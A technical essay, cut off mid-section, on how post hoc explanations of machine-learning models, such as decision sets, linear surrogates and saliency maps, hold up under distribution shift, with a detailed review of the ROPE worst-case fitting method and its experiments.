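# Robust explanations under distribution shift: from tabular classifiers to saliency maps

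## Explanations of classifiers, saliency maps and distribution shift

A post hoc explanation describes a machine-learning model after it has been trained, without altering it. Such explanations are in demand in fields like medicine and criminal justice, where a doctor or a judge may have to act on the output of a model that is too complex to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The analyst treats the model as a black box, a function from inputs to outputs, and tries to explain what it does in a way a person can follow. Some methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, while others also need its derivatives, but the model is called a black box in both cases.

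### Surrogates and fidelity

Many post hoc explanations are surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate the black box. A global surrogate imitates the whole black box, while a local surrogate explains a single prediction and has to match the black box only on nearby inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, favoured local surrogates because it is hard to imitate a complex model everywhere with one short enough to read. They also warned that a feature can matter a great deal to the model overall but hardly at all near a given input, or the reverse. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, objected that a collection of local models does not make clear which model applies to which part of the input space, and they built global surrogates out of rules instead.

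Their building block was the decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules that together act as a classifier. Take an invented black box that labels defendants as high or low risk of reoffending on bail, using their age, prior arrests and missed court dates. An analyst might imitate it with three rules:

- If age is under 30 and prior arrests are 3 or more, then high risk.
- If prior arrests are 2 or more and missed court dates are 1 or more, then high risk.
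- If prior arrests are 1 or fewer and missed court dates are 0, then low risk.

Defendants whom no rule covers get a default label, here low risk. If two rules with different labels covered the same person, the analyst would also need a tie-breaking procedure. The rules in a decision set have no order, so a reader can understand each one by itself. In a decision list, "else" joins the rules, and each applies only when none of the earlier ones do. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) found that people answered questions about decision sets 17% more accurately and 22% faster than questions about decision lists. The default label and the tie-breaker still matter, though, because one or the other decided between 14% and 22% of cases on their datasets.

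A linear surrogate for the same black box could be the score

$$s = \text{arrests} + 2 \times \text{missed dates} - \text{age}/10,$$

with high risk whenever $s$ is positive. The coefficients are the explanation. One missed court date counts for as much as two arrests, and twenty years of age cancel it.

Here are both surrogates beside the black box on ten invented defendants:

| Defendant | Age | Arrests | Missed dates | Black box | Decision set | Linear surrogate |
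|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 4 | 0 | high | high | high |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 0 | low | low | low |
| 3 | 35 | 2 | 1 | high | high | high |
| 4 | 28 | 1 | 0 | low | low | low |
| 5 | 52 | 6 | 0 | low | low | high |
| 6 | 19 | 1 | 0 | high | low | low |
| 7 | 31 | 3 | 2 | high | high | high |
| 8 | 60 | 2 | 1 | low | high | low |
| 9 | 24 | 3 | 1 | high | high | high |
| 10 | 25 | 1 | 1 | low | low | high |

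Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the black box does on a stated set of inputs. For classifiers, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measure it as the share of inputs on which the two outputs agree. With $E$ for the explanation, $B$ for the black box and $N$ inputs,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\,i : E(x_i) = B(x_i)\,\}\bigr|.$$

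The decision set differs from the black box on defendants 6 and 8, so its fidelity is 0.8. The linear surrogate differs on defendants 5, 6 and 10, so its fidelity is 0.7. Fidelity doesn't take into account whether the defendants went on to reoffend, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a very inaccurate classifier. Both values were calculated on these ten defendants and could differ for other people.

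### Saliency maps

Rules and coefficients work for bail data because each column means the same thing for every defendant. But the pixel in row 40, column 90 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, and even a modest image of 224 by 224 pixels has about fifty thousand pixels. Explanations of image classifiers are therefore mostly local, and they usually take the form of a saliency map, which scores each pixel, or other part of the input, by how much it mattered to one prediction. The scores are called attributions, and software normally draws them as a heat map. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such maps a cornerstone of visual explanation and adds that there is no consensus on what they are for. One reason is that several quite different calculations are called saliency maps.

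One of the earliest of these for deep networks is the input gradient, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. An image classifier computes a score $S_c$ for each class $c$ and outputs the class with the highest score. If $S_c$ were linear in the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would be its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near a particular image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function with weights

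$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels at each pixel. Small changes to the pixels that are brightest in the map would move the score most.

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced at least some of the speckle to derivatives that swing sharply between images no human could tell apart. Their remedy averages the gradient map $M_c$ over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

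$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

They found noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range about right and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye because nobody had a correct map to compare with.

Gradients have another weakness, which shows up in a function of one variable. Let $f(x)$ rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stay flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 is the whole reason the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input $x$:

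$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, as it should be. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. With a black baseline, any black pixel scores exactly zero, and Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by pixel values in this way would never highlight a black ball on a white background.

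Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and its last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, $A^k$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid and use the result to weight the grids:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr).$$

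For the networks of the time, $L^c$ was a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretched to the size of the image. It could pick out the cat, but it was too coarse to show that the network classified it as a tiger cat because of its stripes.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch of the image, records how far the class score falls, and repeats this as the patch moves across the image. The method goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Researchers still use these methods with little change. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses 64 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, 64 steps for the integral, and 12-by-12-pixel occlusion patches moved 8 pixels at a time. These settings were chosen by looking at sample maps.

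LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, and SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, are surrogates that also yield saliency maps. Both start by cutting the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels that count as single units. LIME then makes many copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out and queries the black box $f$ on each. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ by minimising

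$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros for the superpixels left visible or hidden in copy $z$, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy departs from the original. The coefficients of $g$ become the scores of the superpixels, with a limit on how many may differ from zero.

In the version of SHAP that works on any black box, Kernel SHAP, the regression is the same but the weights are different. With $M$ superpixels, of which $|z'|$ are visible, the weight is

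$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that this choice makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values. In cooperative game theory, a Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. The theorem doesn't specify what should replace a hidden superpixel. Options include grey and the average of the neighbouring pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP by default fills the gaps from fixed reference data, and so assumes that features are independent. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are plainly not independent.

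Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that all of these calculations except Grad-CAM amount to fitting a linear model around one input.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model or an explanation and the data it is applied to. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the distribution of labels given inputs, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. If $p(y \mid x)$ changes instead, the shift is usually called concept shift. Recent work such as *ShapShift* (2026) keeps this distinction.

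One dataset in the 2020 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues holds the records of about 22,000 patients from two counties in California, each labeled by whether the patient has been diagnosed with diabetes. If the second county's patients are older and heavier, but a patient with a given record is as likely to have diabetes in either county, the difference is covariate shift. For images, suppose a hospital trains a network on its own chest X-rays and a second hospital adopts it. The second hospital's scanner gives higher contrast, its technicians put a marker in a different corner, and more of its patients are very ill. This is also covariate shift, as long as radiologists would read any given picture the same way in both hospitals. If the second hospital defines pneumonia more strictly, there is concept shift as well.

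Only the first kind of shift, a change in the inputs, affects an explanation's fidelity, and the effect can be large. A surrogate imitates the black box, which is a fixed function of the input, so a change in the correct labels can ruin the classifier's accuracy without changing the surrogate's fidelity. In the bail example, a second county might have four defendants in ten like number 6, a nineteen-year-old with one arrest, and six like numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. Both surrogates would then match the black box on six defendants out of ten. The decision set's fidelity would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, even though its rules would be the same.

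Every type of defendant in the second county also appears in the first, and only the proportions differ. A population shift like this is different from a small perturbation of one input, such as adding a year to defendant 9's age or faint noise to a single X-ray. Such perturbations are the usual test of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input or the model changes slightly. An explanation can be stable around every input and still match the black box badly on the inputs that are most common in another population. Lakkaraju and colleagues address both problems by fitting explanations with one minimax objective, which minimises the explanation's error under the worst change in a chosen set.

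Distribution shift matters for explanations because people almost always read them to predict how a model will behave on new data, since they can look up its outputs on data they already have. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this use with a classifier trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old collection of newsgroup messages. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts and 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A second version, trained without many of the features that do not generalise, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have favoured the first version, even though it generalised worse. Crowd workers who saw explanations generally chose the second, because the explanations for the first featured words like "Posting", which occurred almost only in the atheism messages.

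In their better-known image experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw which superpixels had driven the predictions, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The test was small, and the researchers had planted the flaw for the students to find. The students were also drawing conclusions about photographs they had not seen, of wolves on grass and huskies in snow, and those conclusions are only as reliable as the explanation is for those photographs.

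There is reason to doubt that explanations hold under distribution shift. For tabular data, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that a model's gradient at one point does not narrow down its predictions at other points if all we know is that the model is differentiable. It does if the model's gradients and curvature are known to be small. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured explanations that describe a network's hidden activity through a learned dictionary of directions, and reports that they generally lose faithfulness on shifted inputs. For images, *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) still describes a "critical robustness gap".

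Lakkaraju and colleagues ended their 2020 paper with two ideas for further work, the first of which was to extend the technique to other explanations "such as saliency maps". This is a big step. A decision set or a linear surrogate returns a prediction for any new defendant, so anyone can apply it in another county and count how often its predictions match the classifier's. But a saliency map is a grid of numbers for one image. It makes no predictions, and every scan at the second hospital will get a new map. We therefore need to know what should stay true of a saliency map when the images change, and whether anyone can build maps, or networks, for which it demonstrably does.

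## Worst-case training of linear and rule-based explanations

ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations), introduced by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2020, fits a surrogate to the black box, as LIME does. LIME compares the two on random variations of an input, while ROPE searches for the variation where they differ most and compares them there. The surrogate can be a linear model or a decision set, and each needs its own algorithm.

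### The wrong feature with perfect fidelity

The case for ROPE starts from a black box $B$ that has two inputs and uses only the second, and an explanation $E$ that uses only the first:

$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb 1[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb 1[x_1\ge 0].$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Let $x_1$ be a tenant's rent and $x_2$ the tenant's income, both in standard deviations from the average. In a town where the two are always equal, the explanation matches the black box on every tenant. Its fidelity is therefore 1, even though it uses a feature that the black box does not, and more data from the same town would not reveal the mistake.

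In a town with rent control, income and rent may have much less to do with each other. If both still follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation $\rho$, the fidelity is $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$:

| Correlation of rent and income | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the explanation | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Once the two are independent, the explanation does no better than a coin toss.

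The example comes from *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), which uses it to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. In their version, $x_2$ was a feature that people think a model should not use, and $x_1$ was one they would accept. They also built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and wrote two explanations that mentioned neither but matched the classifier on 97.3% and 98.2% of held-out defendants. Of the law students who saw the classifier itself, 9.1% trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 70% and 88% of those who saw one of the two explanations instead. The study split 41 students into four groups, so each percentage rests on about ten people, but the gap is very wide.

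Fidelity can also fall without anyone intending to mislead. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variance in the network's outputs both within that range and in the richest tenth, but only 28.9% in the poorest tenth. The network's outputs may vary less in the poorest tenth, which would explain some of the drop because the measure divides the surrogate's error by their variance. Still, nobody could have predicted from the figure for the training range that fidelity would hold steady in the richest tenth and fall in the poorest.

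### The minimax objective

An ordinary surrogate minimises its average error on the data at hand. If $p$ is the distribution of the inputs and $\ell$ measures the error, the fit is

$$\hat E=\arg\min_{E}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim p}\bigl[\ell(E(x),B(x))\bigr].$$

This leaves the surrogate free to do anything on inputs that are rare or absent under $p$. ROPE therefore considers shifted versions of the population. For a vector $\delta$ with one entry per feature, the shifted distribution is

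$$p_\delta(x)=p(x-\delta),$$

which means that every member of the population moves by the same $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1 for age and 0 for everything else, everyone is a year older. The analyst chooses a shift set $\Delta$ of such vectors, and the best robust explanation is the one whose error is smallest under the worst of them:

$$\hat E=\arg\min_{E}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim p_\delta}\bigl[\ell(E(x),B(x))\bigr].$$

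Finding the worst shift for a whole population can be intractable. Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this with a lemma that bounds the population's worst case by an average of individual worst cases:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb E_{x\sim p_\delta}\bigl[\ell(E(x),B(x))\bigr]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{x\sim p}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\bigl(E(x+\delta),B(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Shifting the population by $\delta$ and averaging the error gives the same number as averaging the error at $x+\delta$ over the original population. Replacing the single $\delta$ on the left-hand side with the worst $\delta$ for each person cannot lower this average, so the right-hand side, which ROPE minimises, is an upper bound on the left.

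The two sides can differ widely. In the first town, suppose rents can move by up to one standard deviation while incomes stay fixed. If every rent rises by the full amount, the explanation fails for tenants whose income is up to one standard deviation below average, who make up 34% of the town. No other change that is the same for all rents makes it fail for more people. But if each rent can move separately, the explanation fails for everyone whose income is within one standard deviation of average, or 68%. A surrogate that used income would have no error in either case, so both criteria lead to the right feature.

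In this example, the looser criterion is also closer to the method's purpose. If every rent rises by the same amount, rent and income stay perfectly correlated. The shifted distributions in the definition therefore don't include the change that motivates the method, in which the features become less correlated. The right-hand side of the lemma includes some of this change, because it covers every population that results from moving each person by their own permitted amount. For instance, if each rent moved by a random amount between −1 and 1, the correlation would drop to 0.87. Full independence would take larger moves.

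### Few features, bounded amounts

The choice of shift set decides which changes an explanation has to survive. Lakkaraju and colleagues start from the idea that people who read an explanation often want to know how the prediction would change if a handful of features changed. Questions about fairness have this form (would the output differ for a defendant of another race?), and so do measures of how important a single variable is. They therefore allow at most $s_0$ features to change, each by at most $\delta_{\max}$:

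$$\tilde\Delta=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_0\le s_0,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\delta_{\max}\}.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest entry in absolute value.

This set is awkward to search because it is not convex, which means that the point halfway between two permitted shifts may be forbidden. With two features and $s_0=1$, the shifts $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both allowed, but their midpoint $(0.5,0.5)$ changes two features and is not. ROPE replaces the count with a budget on the total change, $\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|$:

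$$\Delta=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_1\le s_0,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\delta_{\max}\}.$$

In the two-feature case with a cap of 1, the cross-shaped set of permitted shifts becomes a filled diamond. The new set is a convex polytope, and it contains the old one as long as the cap is no more than 1. With a cap of 2, for example, changing $s_0$ features by the full amount would total $2s_0$ and exceed the budget. Because the budget adds up changes in different columns, one year of age counts as much as one prior arrest unless the analyst rescales them.

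In return for this choice, the explanation gets the effect of each single feature roughly right. Suppose the outputs are numbers, the error is their absolute difference, and the right-hand side of the lemma is at most $\epsilon$. Let $e_i$ be the vector with 1 for feature $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Then for any change $c$ that the shift set permits in that feature,

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\Bigl|\bigl(\hat E(x+ce_i)-\hat E(x)\bigr)-\bigl(B(x+ce_i)-B(x)\bigr)\Bigr|\le 2\epsilon.$$

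The first bracket is how much the explanation's output changes when feature $i$ changes by $c$, and the second is how much the black box's output changes. Their difference equals the explanation's error at $x+ce_i$ minus its error at $x$. Both points are within the shift set, so each error averages at most $\epsilon$ in size, and the difference averages at most $2\epsilon$ in size.

Ordinary fidelity does not provide this guarantee. In the first town, the explanation has perfect fidelity, yet raising rent by one standard deviation changes its output for 34% of tenants and the black box's output for none. An explanation with a small enough $\epsilon$ could not differ this much from the black box. However, the guarantee is an average over the population, so the explanation could still be wrong about the effect for a particular tenant.

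### Fitting a linear explanation

For linear surrogates, and for any other model that gradient descent can fit, ROPE uses adversarial training. Researchers developed this technique to make neural networks resist small malicious changes to their inputs. One step of ROPE's version goes as follows:

1. Take a training input $x$ and calculate the gradient $g$ of the surrogate's error with respect to the input.
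2. Find the shift in $\Delta$ that would increase the error most if the error were linear, which means maximising $g^\top\delta$.
3. Compare the surrogate with the black box at $x+\delta$, and adjust the coefficients to reduce the error there.

In worst-case training of a classifier, the correct label stays the same when the input changes from $x$ to $x+\delta$. For an explanation, the correct output can change with the input, because it is whatever the black box outputs at $x+\delta$.

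Step 2 is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and for this shift set it is easy to solve by hand. Take three features with gradient $g=(0.5,-2,1)$, a total budget of 1.5 and a cap of 1. The second feature has the steepest gradient, so it gets as much of the budget as the cap allows. Its gradient is negative, so the shift is $-1$, and the estimated error rises by 2. That leaves 0.5, which goes to the third feature and adds another 0.5. Nothing is left for the first feature, and the worst shift is

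$$\delta=(0,\,-1,\,0.5),\qquad g^\top\delta=2.5.$$

Without the budget, every feature would move to its cap, giving a shift of $(1,-1,1)$ and an estimated rise of 3.5. The budget concentrates the shift on the features that matter most. In the paper, the budget $s_0$ is a whole number, and with a cap of 1 the linear program has a solution that changes at most $s_0$ features. At least in this step, then, replacing the limit on the number of changed features with a budget doesn't change the largest estimated rise. A smaller cap would spread the same budget over more features.

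The weak point is the gradient, which describes the error only very close to $x$. A shift of 1 may turn a "no" into a "yes" in some column, and a neural network can behave quite differently there. The gradient also depends on how the black box's output changes with the input. An analyst with access to the inside of a neural network can calculate this, but a random forest's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. Lakkaraju and colleagues test ROPE on random forests and boosted trees without explaining how they obtained the gradient.

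Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, add that adversarial training can be slow and sometimes unstable, and that the method seems to suit mainly tabular data. Their alternative, LINEX, fits linear models to several perturbed neighbourhoods of one input and tends to drop features whose gradient changes sign from place to place. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, applied the minimax approach to the advice a bank might give a rejected loan applicant about how to qualify. They wanted the advice to still work after the bank updated its model, so their worst case ranges over changes to the model's parameters. The loop is otherwise much the same.

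### Fitting a decision set

A decision set has no coefficients to adjust, so gradient descent doesn't apply. ROPE adapts an approach that Lakkaraju and colleagues had used in MUSE, their 2019 method for building global surrogates from rules. An algorithm for finding frequent combinations first produces a long list of candidate conditions. In MUSE, each condition had to hold for at least 1% of the data. The method then pairs the conditions with labels to form candidate rules and chooses a small subset of them.

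ROPE chooses the decision set $E$ that maximises

$$-\,\text{disagree}(E)+\lambda\cdot\text{cover}(E)$$

with no more than a fixed number of rules. The cover is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. For the disagreement, take each rule in turn, find the share of inputs to which it applies but for which the black box gives a different label, and add up the shares. The weight $\lambda$ was 5 in the experiments.

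To make this robust, ROPE draws $k$ random shifts $\delta^1,\dots,\delta^k$ from the shift set and changes the disagreement term. A rule with condition $s_i$ and label $c_i$ now counts as wrong about $x$ if the black box gives a different label at any of the shifted inputs:

$$\text{disagree}(E)=\sum_i \Pr_{x\sim p}\Bigl(s_i(x)\ \text{and}\ B(x+\delta^j)\neq c_i\ \text{for some }j\Bigr).$$

The objective checks a rule's condition at $x$ but takes the black box's label from $x+\delta^j$. This deliberate approximation can count errors that the rules would not make on the shifted input and miss errors that they would. One rule for the invented bail classifier gave "high risk" to anyone with at least two arrests and one missed court date. It applies to defendant 3, who is 35 and has two arrests and one missed date. Suppose one sampled shift removes an arrest, and the black box then outputs "low".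 The objective counts the rule as wrong, but with one arrest no rule would apply, and the default label, "low", would be correct. No rule applies to defendant 10, who is 25 and has one arrest and one missed date. If a shift adds an arrest, the rule does apply and gives "high". The black box might still output "low", but the objective would not count the error.

So the objective favours rules whose label matches the black box's everywhere around the people they cover, which keeps the rules away from the black box's decision boundaries. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't measure worst-case fidelity.

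Lakkaraju and colleagues justify the approximation on the grounds that it makes the objective submodular, meaning that adding a rule to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Cover is submodular because a new rule reaches fewer uncovered people when there are already many rules. Disagreement is also submodular because it is a sum with one fixed penalty per rule. The approximation may not be needed for this, since checking each rule's condition at the shifted input would also give one fixed penalty per rule.

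Finding the best subset is still NP-hard, so ROPE uses a local search instead, which *Non-monotone submodular maximization under matroid and knapsack constraints* (2009) introduced for problems of this type. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) gives the steps. The search starts with the single best rule. It deletes a rule or swaps in a candidate whenever that improves the objective by more than a tiny factor, and stops when no such change is left. It then sets the chosen rules aside, runs again on the rest, and keeps the better of the two results.

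With a single constraint, the theory guarantees at least about a quarter of the best possible value. *Beyond 1/3-Approximation* (2026) puts the best general guarantee at 0.401, for a randomised algorithm, and *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026) reaches the same figure without randomness. The 2020 paper's claim that about a quarter is the best known guarantee for such problems is therefore out of date.

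Neither figure is a strong guarantee about the explanation. The theory requires an objective that is never negative, so the proof adds a large constant to it. If the limit is 20 rules, each with a disagreement of at most 1, a constant of 20 is enough. A decision set with no rules then scores 20, and with $\lambda=5$ nothing can score above 25. The empty set would therefore reach at least 80% of the best possible value, so experiments are needed to show whether the search finds good rules.

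### Bail, school and health records

The main experiments use three datasets, each naturally split into two groups by location. One covers about 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, labeled by whether they later committed new crimes. Another covers about 19,000 students in two school districts, labeled by whether they finished high school on time. The third holds the diabetes records from two California counties. For each dataset, Lakkaraju and colleagues picked one group at random, built the explanations on it, and measured fidelity on both groups. The black box was a five-layer neural network.

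They ran ROPE in two ways. In the simple version, a single logistic regression or a single decision set explains the whole black box. In the clustered version, an algorithm first divides the data into $K$ clusters and ROPE fits a separate model to each. A new input gets the model of the cluster whose centre is nearest. For comparison, LIME and SHAP each supplied $K$ local models around representative inputs, and MUSE supplied rules for $K$ regions. Each cell gives the fidelity on the first group and then on the second:

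| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, clustered logistic | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
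| ROPE, clustered decision sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues emphasise the percentage drop in fidelity, which is 15% to 19% for LIME on the three datasets and at most about 7% for every version of ROPE. But an explanation can also have a small drop because it matches the black box poorly both before and after the shift. On the bail data, the single logistic model's fidelity falls only from 0.61 to 0.59, yet LIME still matches the black box more often in the second state, at 0.64. On the school data, the single logistic model's fidelity doesn't drop at all, but it is only 0.57. Giving every student the black box's more common label would achieve at least 0.5.

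The results for the clustered versions are much more convincing. On the bail data, their fidelity in the second state is 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.66 for SHAP, the best rival. They are also at least as good as LIME in the first state, so the robustness doesn't reduce ordinary fidelity. Clustered decision sets beat the best rival on the second group by 11 points for bail, 12 for school and 9 for health.

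It is less clear how much of this gap comes from the worst-case objective, because the experiments don't include clustered models fitted in the ordinary way, without shifts. LIME and SHAP fit each local model around a single input, and the evaluation then applies it to everyone nearby, whereas ROPE fits each model to a whole cluster. That difference alone could account for some of the gap. The table also reports one split per dataset, with no margins of error.

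The results also limit the usefulness of the guarantee about single features. For outputs of 0 and 1, the absolute difference is 1 whenever the labels differ, so a fidelity of 0.61 on the training data means that $\epsilon$ is at least 0.39 and the bound $2\epsilon$ is at least 0.78. An explanation that ignored a feature completely would satisfy that bound even if changing the feature flipped the black box's label for 78% of defendants.

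For boosted trees and random forests, the clustered versions again hold up best, and the single logistic model scores below LIME on the shifted bail data. With support vector machines, even the single logistic model does well. On bail, its score falls from 0.81 to 0.79 under the shift, while LIME's falls from 0.87 to 0.71. One simple model may be enough when the black box is itself close to simple.

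### Synthetic shifts, known models and stability

To control the size of the shift, Lakkaraju and colleagues also generated datasets of 5,000 points with between 2 and 10 normally distributed features. They trained a network on each, built explanations, and then changed the features' correlations, means or variances. Averaged over 100 runs, ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 10% when the correlations changed. MUSE did worst, and LIME and SHAP did only slightly better. When the means or variances changed, LIME and SHAP were closer to ROPE. This fits the rent example, in which the danger was a change in correlation. However, the labels were random, so the networks had only noise to learn, and real classifiers may behave differently.

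High fidelity on a second population doesn't prove that an explanation uses the same features as the black box. In the next experiment, the researchers checked this directly by using logistic regressions and decision sets as the black boxes. They trained each one on the first group, built explanations of it from the second group's data, and compared the contents of the explanations with those of the original model.

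On the bail data, when the original model was a single logistic regression, the distance between its coefficients and the explanation's was 2.69 for ROPE's single logistic model, 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. When the original was a collection of logistic regressions, one per subgroup, the distance was 2.93 for ROPE's clustered version and 4.73 for its single model, hardly better than SHAP's 4.96. When the original was a single decision set, ROPE's decision set shared 6.23 rules with it on average, compared with 4.39 for MUSE.

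These results are the most directly relevant to the original problem, but the comparison with LIME may be unfair. LIME's coefficients normally describe changes in probability, while a logistic regression's describe changes in log odds, which are larger numbers, so part of the distance could come from the difference in units. The comparison with MUSE doesn't have this problem because it counts matching rules.

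Finally, the researchers tested stability by adding a little random noise to every point in a synthetic dataset and rebuilding the explanation. The two explanations were 18% to 21% more alike with ROPE than with LIME, SHAP or MUSE. The researchers had expected this because an explanation fitted to hold at nearby inputs should not change much when the inputs move slightly. They support this claim with the experiment and offer no theorem for it.

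### What the method needs from tabular data

ROPE relies on several features of the tabular setting:

- The explanation gives an output for any input. Without that there would be no error to calculate at $x+\delta$, and so no worst case.
- Each column means the same thing in every row, so a shift such as one more prior arrest can apply to every defendant.
- There are few enough columns for changes in a handful of them to cover the questions people ask, and for a modest number of random shifts to represent the rest.
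- A single explanation serves many inputs. The objective is an average over a population, and the same coefficients or rules have to do well across it.
- The analyst can run the black box on rows that don't exist in the data and, for linear explanations, can also obtain its gradient.
- The shifted rows describe people who could exist.

The last of these often fails even for tables. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to five numerical columns of US census records and found that 72.86% of the resulting rows were physically impossible, for example because they had a negative capital gain. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better, at 73.20%. ROPE's shift set has the same weakness, since it allows a shift to subtract an arrest from someone who has none. An explanation may then lose accuracy on real people in order to fit the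 black box's behaviour on impossible ones.

For images, the 2019 MUSE paper suggested using superpixels as the features. This would reduce the number of features, but a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so a rule about it could not apply to other photographs. It is also unclear which changes to a photograph would correspond to a change in tabular data such as one more arrest. A saliency map makes no predictions, so a worst-case fit of pixel weights would first need a definition of error.

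## What a saliency map says about a network

A rule in a decision set is wrong about a defendant if the black box gives that defendant a different label. A saliency map might give a pixel on a husky's ear a score of 0.03, but it is much less clear what fact about the network would make that score right and 0.05 or zero wrong. Until that is settled, nobody can test whether the map still holds at a second hospital or with a new camera.

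### Claims that could be false

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat explanations as statistics of a function. A saliency map reduces a network to a grid of numbers, much as a mean reduces a dataset to one number. In their terms, a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive idea and the link between the two is clear. The nearest input with a different label meets this condition. It shows what would have to change for the prediction to change, and finding a nearer one would disprove the claim that it is the nearest.

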